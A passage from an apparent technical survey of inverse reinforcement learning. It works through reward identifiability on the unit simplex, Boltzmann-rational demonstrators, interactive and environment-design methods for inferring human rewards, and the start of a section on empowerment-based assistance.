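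In some buildings, though, a non-constant potential passes the test. Suppose a night guard has to change floors at every step and can pick either of the two rooms on the next floor.

| | Upstairs, room A | Upstairs, room B | Downstairs, room C | Downstairs, room D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Second reward | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Both rewards lie on the simplex. The second adds 0.1 to each room upstairs and subtracts 0.1 from each room downstairs. Because the guard has to change floors at every step, this raises the discounted total for a guard who starts upstairs by 0.1 − 0.1γ + 0.1γ² − … = 0.1 / (1 + γ) under every policy. A guard with either reward alternates between B and D, and a Boltzmann-rational guard makes the same mistakes equally often under both. If the rules changed so that the guard could stay put, a guard with the first reward would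 settle in D and a guard with the second would settle in B. A learner that had picked the wrong reward would then send the guard to the wrong floor.

### Next states and states never reached

When the reward may depend on the next state, moving reward between the possible outcomes of a single action doesn't change behaviour as long as the action's average reward stays the same. Suppose a lift stops at A or B with equal probability. Rewards of 4 for A and 0 for B have the same average as 2 and 2, or −8 and 12. If the lift is changed to stop at A nine times in ten, the three averages become 3.6, 2 and −6.

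In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate prove that this can ruin transfer. If the transition probabilities in the new environment differ from the old ones in even one state, the learned reward may be as far from the true one as their measure allows. The theorem covers optimal, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised demonstrators. It doesn't apply when rewards depend only on states, because nothing can be redistributed, but the night guard example shows that transfer can still fail in that case.

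Locking the third room leaves a different gap. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 makes single choices between the other two rooms, and we infer from these choices that r₁ − r₂ = 0.429. r₃ could be anything unless we require the reward to lie on the simplex, which limits r₃ to between 0 and 0.571. The reward is then somewhere between (0.714, 0.286, 0) and (0.429, 0, 0.571), with r₁ and r₂ both falling as r₃ rises. We still don't know whether the locked room is the worst or the best.

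A similar problem arises when an optimal demonstrator never enters a room that they could enter. The room's reward could be anything too low to make entering worthwhile, which leaves a wide range of possible values. A Boltzmann-rational person eventually visits every state they can reach, so only unreachable states remain unobserved.

### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh separate two sources of ambiguity. Representational unidentifiability covers constant rewards and the choice of units, and no experiment can remove it. Experimental unidentifiability arises because one environment may not distinguish two rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Each environment yields its own set of linear inequalities, and the remaining rewards satisfy all of them. If the learner can choose any transition probabilities on a fixed set of states, it can identify the reward's affine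 class with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically.

A lottery shows why this works. The person in the second room can either stay there forever or take a gamble that sends them permanently to the first room with probability p and otherwise to the third. With rewards (5, 2, 0), staying is worth 20 and the gamble's destination is worth 50p on average, so the person gambles when p exceeds 0.4. Each answer lets the learner halve the range that could contain this threshold, and ten answers narrow it to less than 0.001. The result is the normalised reward (1, 0.4, 0), or (0.714, 0.286, 0) after division by the sum. Multiplying all three rewards by 7 would leave the threshold at 0.4, so the learner cannot recover the scale from lotteries.

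The method assumes that the person values a gamble by its average reward. People are often averse to risk, and someone who refused the gamble until p reached 0.6 would lead the learner to infer the reward (1, 0.6, 0).

Learners can rarely design an environment from scratch. For a learner that must choose from a given list, Amin and Singh propose a greedy algorithm that repeatedly picks the environment expected to reveal the most about the reward. They prove that it comes within logarithmic factors of the best selection.

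### A known reward added to the unknown one

Scale becomes identifiable once the person also responds to a reward that the learner knows. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the human's reward in each task as

Y = θ + R

θ stands for lasting preferences, such as courtesy to other drivers, and R is the known reward for the task at hand, such as parking the car. They call two values of θ equivalent only if they lead to the same optimal policies for every environment and every R. Under this definition, θ and θ′ are equivalent if and only if they differ by a constant.

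Once a task reward is added, scaling θ can change behaviour. Suppose one person has θ = (0.5, 0.2, 0) and another has double that, (1, 0.4, 0). With no task reward, both go to the first room. If the second room then carries a task reward of 0.4 per step, it is worth 0.6 to the first person, who moves there, and 0.8 to the other, who stays in the first room for 1. Each person's choice shows whether they value the first room over the second by more or less than 0.4, in the known units of the task reward.

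Their identification algorithm sets the reward of one reference state to zero. From every other state the person can either stay or go to the reference state for good. If the person stays in state s when the task reward there is R(s), then θ(s) ≥ −R(s), and if they leave, θ(s) ≤ −R(s). Suppose θ(s) is 0.3 and the learner knows only that it lies between −1 and 1. The person stays when R(s) = 0, leaves when R(s) = −0.5 and stays when R(s) = −0.25, which narrows θ(s) to between 0.25 and 0.5. The number of demonstrations needed for accuracy ε grows as log(1/ε), and it doesn't depend on the number of states because each demonstration tests them all at once. Ten demonstrations are enough for an error below 0.001.

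If θ lies on the simplex, its entries sum to 1, which fixes the remaining constant and makes θ unique. But converting a reward to the simplex can now change which room appears better. With θ = (5, 2, 0) and R = (0, 2, 0), the person prefers the first room, by 5 to 4. If we replace θ by (0.714, 0.286, 0) and leave R alone, the second room appears better, by 2.286 to 0.714. Dividing R by 7 as well would preserve the original preference.

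Amin and colleagues also consider a learner that can't choose its tasks. It proposes a policy for each task, and the human demonstrates a better one only when the proposal loses more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid containing every θ still possible and proposes the best policy for the θ at its centre. Each correction shows that the human's policy is better than the learner's under the true θ, which rules out the half of the ellipsoid on one side of a plane through the centre. The learner then draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half. If θ has d unknown components, the learner makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, whatever order the tasks arrive in. It may still never identify θ. If the same task keeps returning, for example, the learner copies the first demonstration and learns nothing more about θ, but the human loses nothing as a result.

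### Canonical representatives

Comparing two learned rewards requires a rule that picks one representative from each class of equivalent rewards. These rules differ in which rewards they treat as equivalent. The table shows the results of applying four of them to (5, 2, 0) and to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which lies on the simplex and belongs to the same affine class.

| Rule | Result for (5, 2, 0) | Result for (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
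|---|---|---|
| Smallest entry 0, largest 1 (Amin and Singh) | (1, 0.4, 0) | (1, 0.4, 0) |
| Smallest entry 0, sum 1 (edge of the simplex) | (0.714, 0.286, 0) | (0.714, 0.286, 0) |
| Third room as reference, set to 0 (Amin and colleagues) | (5, 2, 0) | (0.5, 0.2, 0) |
| Mean 0, length 1 | (0.749, −0.094, −0.656) | (0.749, −0.094, −0.656) |

The reference-state rule keeps the scale, which is necessary when a known task reward has given the scale a meaning. The last rule simplifies one that Skalse and Abate use in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their version first removes potential shaping and redistribution, then divides by the length of what remains. They prove that a small distance between two rewards in this form is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss from optimising one instead of the other. Distances between raw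 points on the simplex lack this property. For example, (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) is very close to (0.33, 0.33, 0.34), but an optimal person goes to the first room under the first reward and to the third room under the second.

### What each kind of data can determine

Demonstrations are only one source of evidence about a reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse and colleagues treat each source as a function from rewards to data and group the rewards that produce the same data. A source is good enough for a purpose if all the rewards in each group would serve that purpose equally well. The last column of the table shows what their results imply for state rewards on the simplex when the person can reach every state.

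| Unlimited data of this kind | What it leaves undetermined | What is left on the simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy, with every optimal action taken sometimes | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Usually a whole region |
| Boltzmann-rational policy, β known | Potential shaping and redistribution | One point, except in cases like the night guard's |
| Noisy comparisons of path fragments, β known | Rewards of impossible transitions | One point |
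| Noiseless comparisons of path fragments | At least positive scaling, in some environments much more | One point at best |
| Preferences between lotteries over whole paths | Positive scaling, some potential shaping, unreachable transitions | At least a segment towards the centre |

Noisy comparisons reveal the most about a reward because they include a comparison with doing nothing. If a person prefers one step in a room to an empty path with probability P, the room's reward is (1/β) ln(P / (1 − P)). For a reward of 0.714 and β = 1, P is 67 per cent. This fixes the constant and the scale without using the simplex. However, this result depends heavily on the noise having exactly the Boltzmann form, as Skalse and colleagues point out.

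Noiseless comparisons of fragments also determine the additive constant, because fragments differ in length, but they don't determine the scale. Requiring the reward's entries to sum to one then fixes the scale. This constraint removes one unknown, and which one depends on what the data leave undetermined.

Most of these sources determine the reward well enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment. The exception is noiseless comparisons of fragments, which in some environments reveal only the order of the rewards. For example, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 have the same order as 0, 1 and 10, but getting the middle reward for certain is better than a one-in-four chance of the top reward (and otherwise 0) with the first set, and worse with the second.

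### Demonstrators who randomise

An entropy-regularised demonstrator maximises reward plus 1/β times the entropy of their own choices. The resulting policy resembles a Boltzmann-rational one, except that the values take the person's future randomness into account. Cao and colleagues describe every reward that fits such a policy. If π(a|s) is the observed probability of action a in state s, T(s′|s, a) is the transition probability and v is any function of the states, then

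f(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

is a reward that produces π, and v is the person's value function under it. There are no others. The three rooms with three moves each have nine rewards of this kind. The choice probabilities supply two independent numbers per room, or six in all, so three numbers stay free, one v for each room.

Setting v to zero gives f = (1/β) ln π, the reward of a person who likes each action as much as they appear to and doesn't care where it leads. Someone who often walks to the first room may like the room or the walk. If the reward depends only on the room, the second explanation is ruled out. In the three-room example, the choice probabilities then determine the reward up to a constant, which the unit-simplex constraint fixes.

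Without that restriction, the learner can observe the same person under two discount factors or two sets of transition probabilities. This helps because a person's interest in a destination depends on their patience, while a taste for walking doesn't. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments identify the reward up to a constant if they differ enough for the two sets of equations to determine the values. In the three rooms, discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 are enough. Factors of 0.90 and 0.89 also work in principle, but the calculation divides by the difference between them, so it multiplies errors in the estimated probabilities by about 100 instead of 2.5.

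Watching someone act under a deadline can serve the same purpose as watching them in a second environment. With two steps left, the person cares where their next move takes them, but with one step left they don't, except for any known final reward. If moves are deterministic, the person can stay in the starting state, and every other state is at most d moves away, then watching tasks of d + 1 steps identifies an unchanging reward up to a constant. For the three rooms, two steps are enough. For the night guard's building, no number of steps is enough, because the starting floor and the number of steps taken determine which floor the guard is on. Cao and colleagues use the same cancellation between groups of states to prove that the reward can't be identified up to a constant in such cases.

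### How quickly the estimate improves

These results assume unlimited data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound the error after n demonstrated paths. Their learner looks for the weights θ under which the demonstrations fall least short of the best entropy-regularised policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor, the estimate θ̂ satisfies

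‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ d* log(1/δ) / n + B² log²(1/δ) / (λ* n²)

θ* is the best-fitting list of weights, B limits the total size of the features along a path, and d* is an effective number of dimensions. The norm on the left counts an error more heavily if it would change behaviour more, and λ* is the smallest such weight in any direction. The squared error falls as 1/n, so halving the error itself takes four times as many demonstrations. Earlier guarantees for how well the learner imitates the expert improved only as 1/√n, and those for recovering the weights required the demonstrator to cover all states.

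The theorem requires tasks of fixed length, independent demonstrations, a reward that is a weighted sum of bounded features, and enough data to pass a threshold. Different weights must also lead to different behaviour. A reward with one free weight per state violates that condition, because adding the same amount to every weight leaves behaviour unchanged. Restricting the weights to the unit simplex prevents this by fixing their sum. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that their analysis also extends to equivalence classes of weights.

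If each move has only one possible outcome and the demonstrator is entropy-regularised, d* equals d/β, where d is the number of weights. Under these conditions, no estimator can improve on the 1/n rate by more than logarithmic factors. When outcomes are random, the upper and lower bounds may differ.

A more reliable person's reward isn't always easier to estimate, because the norm in the formula also depends on β. For a million single picks by someone with reward (0.714, 0.286, 0), the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error for the gap between the first two rooms of 0.0023 at β = 1, 0.0007 at β = 7 and 0.0036 at β = 20. At β = 20 the person picks the second room only about once in 5,300 tries, so there is little evidence about how much worse it is.

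The guarantee still holds if the demonstrator isn't entropy-regularised, but θ* is then only the best fit within the wrong model and may not represent what the person wants.

### Separating the reward from the planning method

Every result so far assumes that the learner knows how the person turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), considered a learner that has to infer both the reward and that process from the same observations. According to Skalse and Abate's summary of the result in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, degenerate solutions always exist, and preferring the simplest joint explanation doesn't rule them out.

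Someone who picks the three rooms 94.7, 4.7 and 0.6 per cent of the time could be Boltzmann-rational with reward (0.714, 0.286, 0) and β = 7. The same percentages follow from reward (0, 0.375, 0.625) and β = −8, meaning the person reliably picks what they like least. They could also result from pure habit, in which case the reward could be any point on the simplex. Normalising the reward does not rule out any of these explanations.

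Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't identify the true one either. The habit explanation needs only a description of the behaviour. Any combination of a reward and a planning method that reproduces the behaviour also contains that description, so it can't be much simpler. An accurate account of a real person, with their biases listed separately from their wishes, is likely to be longer.

One response is to use more psychologically realistic models of behaviour. Skalse and Abate cite models of people who discount the future hyperbolically, giving extra weight to the present, and of people who are sensitive to risk. They also report that Chan and colleagues (2021) found large errors in the inferred reward when the behavioural model was wrong, and smaller errors as the model improved. This is encouraging, but it requires a way to tell which model is better. Shah and colleagues (2019) instead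 learned the planning method and the reward in separate steps, and had serious practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate accept that no behavioural model will be exactly right and work out how wrong it can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

A known task reward also helps somewhat here. Suppose we pay a person an extra 10 for being in the third room. A maximiser with reward (5, 2, 0) moves there. Someone acting from habit stays in the first room, and so does a minimiser with reward (−5, −2, 0), because the payment makes the third room worth 10. But this test assumes that the person welcomes the money. A minimiser who counts the payment as −10 would also move to the third room, so the learner must make at least one assumption about what people want before it can infer the rest.

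## Interactive inverse reinforcement learning: searching for the reward on the simplex

A machine that shares a building with a person can change the person's situation, for example by deciding which doors to open, and then watch how the person responds. Kleine Büning and colleagues built their 2022 model on this possibility. In each episode, the machine commits to a policy, the human sees it and picks a policy in response, and both act until the episode ends. This is a Stackelberg game, meaning that one player commits first. Both players know the transition function, but the machine never observes the rewards it receives, so the human's responses are its only evidence about them.

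The machine's policy in effect sets the human's environment, in which the probability of each next state is an average over the machine's actions.

### From a response to a linear program

Suppose that the human always responds optimally and that the machine sees the whole policy, including what the human would do in rooms they never entered. Ng and Russell's condition for optimality still holds, except that the transition tables now depend on the machine's policy. A reward r fits the response if and only if, for every human action b,

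(P_RH − P_Rb)(I − γP_RH)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

P_RH is the transition table when both players follow their policies, and P_Rb is the table when the human always takes action b instead. As in Amin and Singh's experiments, each new environment adds linear inequalities to the earlier ones.

By a lemma in the paper, if r satisfies the inequalities, so does every reward λ₁r + λ₂ with λ₁ ≥ 0. This set is slightly larger than the affine class defined earlier because λ₁ can be zero, which gives a constant reward that no observation can rule out.

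Since scale and constant don't affect optimal behaviour, Kleine Büning and colleagues look for the reward on the unit simplex only. The restriction also has a practical use. Without it, the machine could multiply any consistent reward by a million and still satisfy every inequality, so a search for the largest value of some linear objective might never end. Their algorithm repeats five steps:

1. The machine commits to a policy.
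2. It observes the human's response.
3. It adds the new inequalities to the old ones.
4. It draws a random list of numbers c and finds the reward on the simplex that maximises c₁r₁ + … + cₙrₙ subject to all the inequalities. If the answer is the constant reward, it draws c again.
5. It computes the best pair of policies for this reward and commits to its own half in the next episode.

The fourth step is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The fifth step is justified because, if the machine plays its policy from the best pair, an optimal human will respond with a policy at least as good as the human policy in that pair.

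In the three-room example with all doors open, the person always goes to the first room, so r₁ ≥ r₂ and r₁ ≥ r₃. On the triangle, these inequalities leave a four-sided region with corners (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and the centre. A linear program reaches its maximum at a corner. For c = (0.2, 0.9, 0.4), the corners score 0.2, 0.55, 0.3 and 0.5, so the machine adopts (1/2, 1/2, 0). For c = (0.2, 0.8, 0.8), the centre scores highest, at 0.6, and the machine has to draw c again.

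This second outcome is common in a small problem, although Kleine Büning and colleagues call it unlikely. In the three rooms, the optimum is at the centre whenever c₁ is the only entry of c below the average of the three, which happens one time in six if the entries are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. It becomes more common as the machine learns. When only the affine class of the true reward is left, the region is a line segment with the centre at one end, and a random objective has its optimum at that end half the time. Redrawing takes little computation, but an implementation that omitted it would often plan for a person with no preferences.

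Every other corner lies on the boundary of the simplex, where at least one state has a reward of zero. The inequalities' boundary lines all pass through the centre, so any consistent reward inside the triangle can be moved outwards until it reaches an edge. The program always returns a reward whose smallest entry is 0 and whose sum is 1, although nothing in the human's behaviour favours that version.

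### An environment that singles out one affine class

The strongest theorem in the paper assumes that the machine can give the human any transition probabilities. A single environment is then enough to narrow the possible rewards to the affine class of the true reward and the constant reward, because some policy of the machine has an optimal response that no other reward can explain.

For a person with reward (5, 2, 0), the proof constructs an environment with two buttons. Button A always sends them to one of three rooms, each with probability 1/3. The effect of button B depends on where they are.

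| Current room | B leads to first room | B leads to second room | B leads to third room | Average next reward, A | Average next reward, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7/15 | 0 | 8/15 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Second | 3/15 | 10/15 | 2/15 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Third | 0 | 3/8 | 5/8 | 2.33 | 0.75 |

Pressing A everywhere is optimal. In the first room, this implies 5r₂ ≥ 2r₁ + 3r₃, and in the second room it implies the reverse inequality, so r₂ = 0.4r₁ + 0.6r₃. The choice in the third room adds r₁ ≥ r₃. The second room's reward is therefore 40 per cent of the way from the third room's reward to the first's, which describes the affine class of (5, 2, 0).

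The precision depends on how the person breaks ties. In the first two rooms they have no preference between the buttons, and the argument works because they happen to press the same one in both. Pressing A in the first room and B in the second would be equally optimal, but both choices would then imply the same inequality, r₂ ≥ 0.4r₁ + 0.6r₃, and leave a whole region of rewards possible.

The numbers in the table also depend on the reward the machine is trying to find, so Kleine Büning and colleagues give a corollary for checking a guess. The machine builds the environment suited to a candidate reward and checks whether the person's response rules out every reward outside that candidate's class. A person with reward (5, 3, 0), for example, would press A in the first room and B in the second, because B usually keeps them in the second room, which they now like more. Because of the ties, a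 correct guess may also fail the check on any one occasion. Amin and Singh's lotteries need several rounds but no initial guess.

Kleine Büning and colleagues call the assumption about transitions very strong. Their maze violates it, since a cart can't move from one corner to the opposite one in a single step, however the doors are arranged. They add that the machine doesn't usually need to identify the affine class, because other rewards may lead to the same optimal policies.

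### When the losses stop

Regret in one episode is the value of the machine's best possible commitment minus the value of the one it made. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that average regret falls to zero with probability one under two conditions. The first is that the human responds optimally and breaks ties at random. The second is that whenever the machine's plan is a mistake, at least one optimal response to it is suboptimal under the reward the machine currently assumes.

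The second condition can fail in a simple game. Suppose the person starts each episode in the third room and the machine can unlock the door to either the first room or the second, but not both, so the person never gets to choose between those two. The person's reward is (5, 2, 0). If the machine unlocks the first room, the person walks in, which shows that r₁ ≥ r₃. If it unlocks the second, the person walks in there too, which shows that r₂ ≥ r₃.

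The remaining corners are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and the centre. After discarding the centre, the algorithm picks each of the other two half the time and unlocks the matching door. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first door leads to a value of 45 and the second to 18, so the average regret stays at 13.5 per episode forever. If the algorithm unlocked one of the doors at random at each step, it could see which door the person tried. It never does this because it always takes the action that seems best under the reward it currently assumes, and for either reward that means unlocking one door for certain.

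When the condition holds, the proof divides the simplex into finitely many regions, and the same responses are optimal throughout each region. Every mistake has some chance of eliminating the region that contains the assumed reward, so the mistakes eventually stop, though the proof does not establish how quickly.

### Segments of equivalent rewards

Even when the machine has found the right affine class, all the rewards on a segment of the triangle, running from just beside the centre to an edge, remain possible. These rewards lie in the same direction from the centre and differ only in their distance from it.

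If w is again the fraction of the way from the centre to the edge, the segment for (5, 2, 0) includes these three points:

| Reward | w | Deviation from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| (0.467, 0.317, 0.217) | 0.35 | (0.133, −0.017, −0.117) |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.7 | (0.267, −0.033, −0.233) |
| (0.714, 0.286, 0) | 1 | (0.381, −0.048, −0.333) |

The deviations are multiples of one another, so if the person never makes a mistake, no choice of doors, buttons or lotteries can distinguish the three rewards.

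### Distance and inverse temperature

A Boltzmann-rational person will confuse two rooms more often if they care little about the difference between them, but also if they are unreliable, so their mistakes alone can't be used to measure the distance.

To see exactly how the two explanations trade off, write the reward in each of n states as 1/n + d(s), where the deviations d(s) add up to zero. The constant part adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it cancels when we compare actions. Multiplying every deviation by a positive number multiplies the remaining values by the same number. If Q(s, b; d) is the value of action b in state s, computed from the deviations alone, the person chooses b with probability proportional to

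exp(β Q(s, b; d)) = exp(Q(s, b; βd))

The behaviour depends on β and d only through their product, so doubling every deviation and halving β leaves all choice probabilities unchanged in every state of every environment the machine could create.

We can identify at most the product, and for state rewards we can identify it except in cases like the night guard's. This follows from setting β to 1 in the result that Skalse and Abate prove for a known β in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their proof works because the choice probabilities and the actions' advantages (how far each action falls short of the best) determine each other.

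Someone who picks the three rooms 94.7, 4.7 and 0.6 per cent of the time could have reward (0.714, 0.286, 0) and β = 7, or (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and β = 10, or (0.467, 0.317, 0.217) and β = 20. In each case βw is 7. Because w can't exceed 1, we can infer from these choices that β is at least 7, but we can't infer an upper limit.

In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) use the same exchange to standardise their model's features. They divide all the features by a number R and multiply the inverse temperature by R, which leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged.

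### What the priors contribute

When the human makes mistakes, Kleine Büning and colleagues use a Bayesian method. The machine starts with a uniform prior on the simplex for the reward and an exponential prior for the inverse temperature β, which favours small values. After each episode, it updates its belief about both by multiplying the prior by the probabilities of the actions it saw. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, had already inferred the reward and inverse temperature together in this way, with a gamma prior for the temperature.

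The belief has no simple formula, so the algorithm samples from it. At each step, it proposes a new β and a neighbouring reward on a fine grid over the simplex, then accepts or rejects them according to how well they fit the data. Kleine Büning and colleagues found this more efficient and robust than drawing proposals from a Dirichlet distribution.

With unlimited data, the machine would learn the direction of the reward and the product K = βw. The split between β and w would still come from the priors. Under the uniform prior, the probability that w is below x equals xⁿ⁻¹, because shrinking the simplex towards its centre by a factor x shrinks its volume by that power. If the prior for β has mean m, the belief about w after unlimited observation has density proportional to

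wⁿ⁻³ exp(−K / (mw)), for 0 < w ≤ 1

More data can't narrow this distribution. The table shows what it implies for the three rooms when K = 7. The last column gives the share of first-room picks a machine would predict by combining the average reward with the average β. The true share is 94.7 per cent.

| Prior mean of β | Average w | Average reward | Average β | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
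| 1 | 0.90 | (0.678, 0.290, 0.032) | 7.8 | 94.8% |
| 10 | 0.71 | (0.603, 0.300, 0.098) | 11.1 | 96.3% |
| 100 | 0.56 | (0.547, 0.307, 0.146) | 19.3 | 99.0% |

All three average rewards lie on the right segment, so a machine would lose nothing with an optimal partner, but it might with an unreliable one. Kleine Büning and colleagues average the sampled rewards and the sampled values of β separately, then plan with the two averages. Because samples with a small w have a large β, the product of the averages is larger than the average of the products, so the machine overestimates the person's reliability.

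One of their counterexamples shows how this can lead to a wrong decision. The person chooses between a room worth 3 and a corridor. At the end of the corridor, the machine either opens a door to a room worth 1 or keeps it shut, leaving the person with nothing. Once the person is in the corridor, opening the door is better, but committing to keep it shut makes the person less likely to enter the corridor in the first place. Without discounting and with β = 1, the shut door yields 2.86 on average and the open door 2.76. With β = 0.4, the open door is better, by 2.38 to 2.31. The two are equal at a β of about 0.52, so a machine that estimated 0.6 when the true value was 0.4 would keep the door shut and get a slightly lower average reward. Kleine Büning and colleagues use the example to prove that with such a partner, there may be no single commitment that is best from every starting state. A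 machine that kept each sampled reward together with its own β would avoid this source of error, since the best commitment also depends only on their product.

The uniform prior becomes much more informative as the number of states grows. With 392 states, as in the maze experiment below, it puts 98 per cent of its probability on rewards more than 99 per cent of the way to the boundary. This nearly settles the scale before any data arrive. (It also favours some kinds of preference over others.)

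The prior on β then has to suit that scale. The maze contains three prizes worth 1, 2 and 3. If we attach each prize's value to the four states in which the cart has reached the prize and the prize is still there, the entries sum to 24. A human with β = 10 in the original units would therefore need β = 240 on the simplex. An exponential prior with a mean of 10 assigns a probability of about 4 in 100 billion to values of 240 or more. Enough data can overcome such a prior, but early on the machine would tend to interpret purposeful moves as noise.

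### Measuring the human's reliability separately

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimate β from a task whose reward the learner knows. In their experiments, the human gives five responses for each of four known rewards, and the learner fits β to these before inferring an unknown reward. This resolves the trade-off if the human is equally reliable in both tasks. In the three rooms, a calibrated β of 10 would leave (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) as the only possible reward on the simplex.

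Calibration also makes the simplex an assumption that can be wrong, rather than just a convention. If the calibrated β is 1, no reward on the simplex produces pick rates of 94.7, 4.7 and 0.6 per cent. The closest fit is (1, 0, 0), which predicts only 58 per cent for the first room and gives the second and third rooms the same reward. The true reward, (5, 2, 0), sums to 7 in the units of the calibration task, and forcing the sum to 1 loses the information that the second room is better than the third.

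Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, because the learner then treated the human's mistakes as evidence about the reward. They recommend guessing low when in doubt. With unlimited picks in the three rooms and a reward confined to the simplex, guessing high is better. A learner that assumes β = 20 settles on (0.467, 0.317, 0.217), which has the right optimal policies, while one that assumes β = 1 can't rank the two worse rooms. Overconfidence was a bigger danger in Ghosal and colleagues' simulation because the learner had only five responses.

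### The maze and the random environments

Kleine Büning and colleagues tested both algorithms in simulation. In the first test, a game called Maze-Maker, the players steer a cart through a 7 × 7 grid to collect prizes. At each step, the machine unlocks two of the four doors around the cart and the human chooses a direction. A move succeeds 80 per cent of the time and otherwise takes the cart to a random neighbouring cell. Only the human knows where the prizes are, and each prize disappears once collected. The second test used randomly generated environments with 200 states, four actions for each player and randomly drawn rewards. Both tests used a discount factor of 0.9.

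The comparison learner saw the human respond only to the machine's first, randomly chosen policy, as in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. When the human was optimal and the learners observed complete policies, the interactive algorithm's regret dropped well below the comparison learner's within a few episodes in both environments. These results are averages over five runs.

In the harder version, the human was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, the machine didn't know β, and it saw only one path of random length per episode. Regret, averaged over ten runs, again fell as the episodes went on. The comparison learner, which collected more paths from the same environment, also improved, but more slowly, so a path through a new environment was more informative than another path through an old one.

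The experiments used only a simulated human, which behaved exactly as the machine's model assumed. Equivalent rewards have the same regret, so regret can't show whether the machine found the right point on the segment. The comparison learner had only one environment, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing environments using the current estimate and how much came from variety alone.

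### Choosing environments for what they teach

Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis addressed that last question in later work with Villin. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the learner picks an environment directly, for instance by adding obstacles to a maze, and then watches an expert act in it. The learner no longer has to earn reward while learning, so it can choose environments purely for what they reveal about the expert's reward.

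It uses a criterion called maximin Bayesian regret. For each available environment, the learner finds the policy that loses least on average over the rewards it still considers possible. It then picks the environment where this policy's average loss is largest. In the game with two doors, suppose the learner thinks (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are equally likely and can now leave both doors open. With only one door open, the best policy loses nothing. With both open, any policy loses half the attainable value on average, so the learner opens both and learns from the person's choice which reward is correct.

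Uncertainty about states that no good policy would visit does not affect the criterion. When the largest such loss is zero, the average of the remaining rewards is optimal in every available environment, even if the reward itself is still uncertain. The undetermined scale still has some influence, because a possible reward close to the centre of the simplex has small losses everywhere and so affects the choice less than an equivalent one near the edge.

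In a maze experiment with three goal squares and several strips of lava, the learner saw two expert paths in each of three mazes. It located all three goals and the lava when it chose the mazes by this criterion, but found only the nearest goal when it watched the expert in one fixed maze. Random obstacles also failed to reveal all the goals, and some blocked the expert completely. Kleine Buening and colleagues rescaled the estimated rewards to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, which removes any difference in position along a segment.

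A larger test measured how well policies trained on the learned rewards performed in environments where the learner had never seen the expert. The test used three simulated robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, and every method used 50 expert paths in total. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches the expert.

| Task | Environments chosen by regret | Environments chosen at random | One environment |
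|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

The average score over the four tasks rose from 36.5 with one environment to 50.5 with several random ones, and to 56.8 when the environments were chosen by regret. Variety alone therefore accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, random choice did slightly better than choice by regret, though the differences are within the noise. On Swimmer, copying the expert's actions scored 130, higher than any method that learned a reward.

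The same idea works when the human compares paths instead of demonstrating them. In *CRED* (2026), a robot selects an environment, generates two paths in it and asks the person which they prefer.

Bergerault and colleagues prove how fast the leader can learn, which the 2022 paper does not, but for a simpler game. Each round is a single move, and the entropy-regularised follower has its own reward (a poacher avoiding rangers, for instance), which is a weighted sum of d known features. They prove that in some games a leader who never changes policy can't be sure of getting its loss below a fixed level, however many responses it sees. Their algorithm varies the policy to make the responses informative, and after K rounds its loss is at most of order d/√K, ignoring logarithms. No method can guarantee a loss below about √(d/K)/44 times the leader's largest reward. Both bounds shrink as 1/√K, so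 halving the loss takes roughly four times as many rounds.

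## The empowerment bound under a uniform prior on the simplex

A machine can also help without inferring the reward, by making sure that the person's actions have a large effect on what happens next. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Vivek Myers, Evan Ellis and colleagues train assistants this way and offer a theorem linking the method to the person's reward. Rewards on the simplex appear only in the theorem, which assumes a uniform prior over them. The assistants did well in simulation, but the theorem has serious problems. Most of them involve the scale of the reward and the constant added to it, which affect the theorem even though they don't affect optimal behaviour.

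### Effective empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions influence its future. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the idea in 2005, defining it as the most information that a sequence of actions could carry about the resulting state, over all the ways the agent might choose those actions. In *AvE* (2020), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues applied it to assistance by having a machine try to increase a person's control over their surroundings instead of inferring their goal.

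Myers and colleagues use the information under the policies actually in use, which they call effective empowerment. At each step it depends on the mutual information

I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t) = average of log [ P(s⁺ | s_t, a_t) / P(s⁺ | s_t) ]

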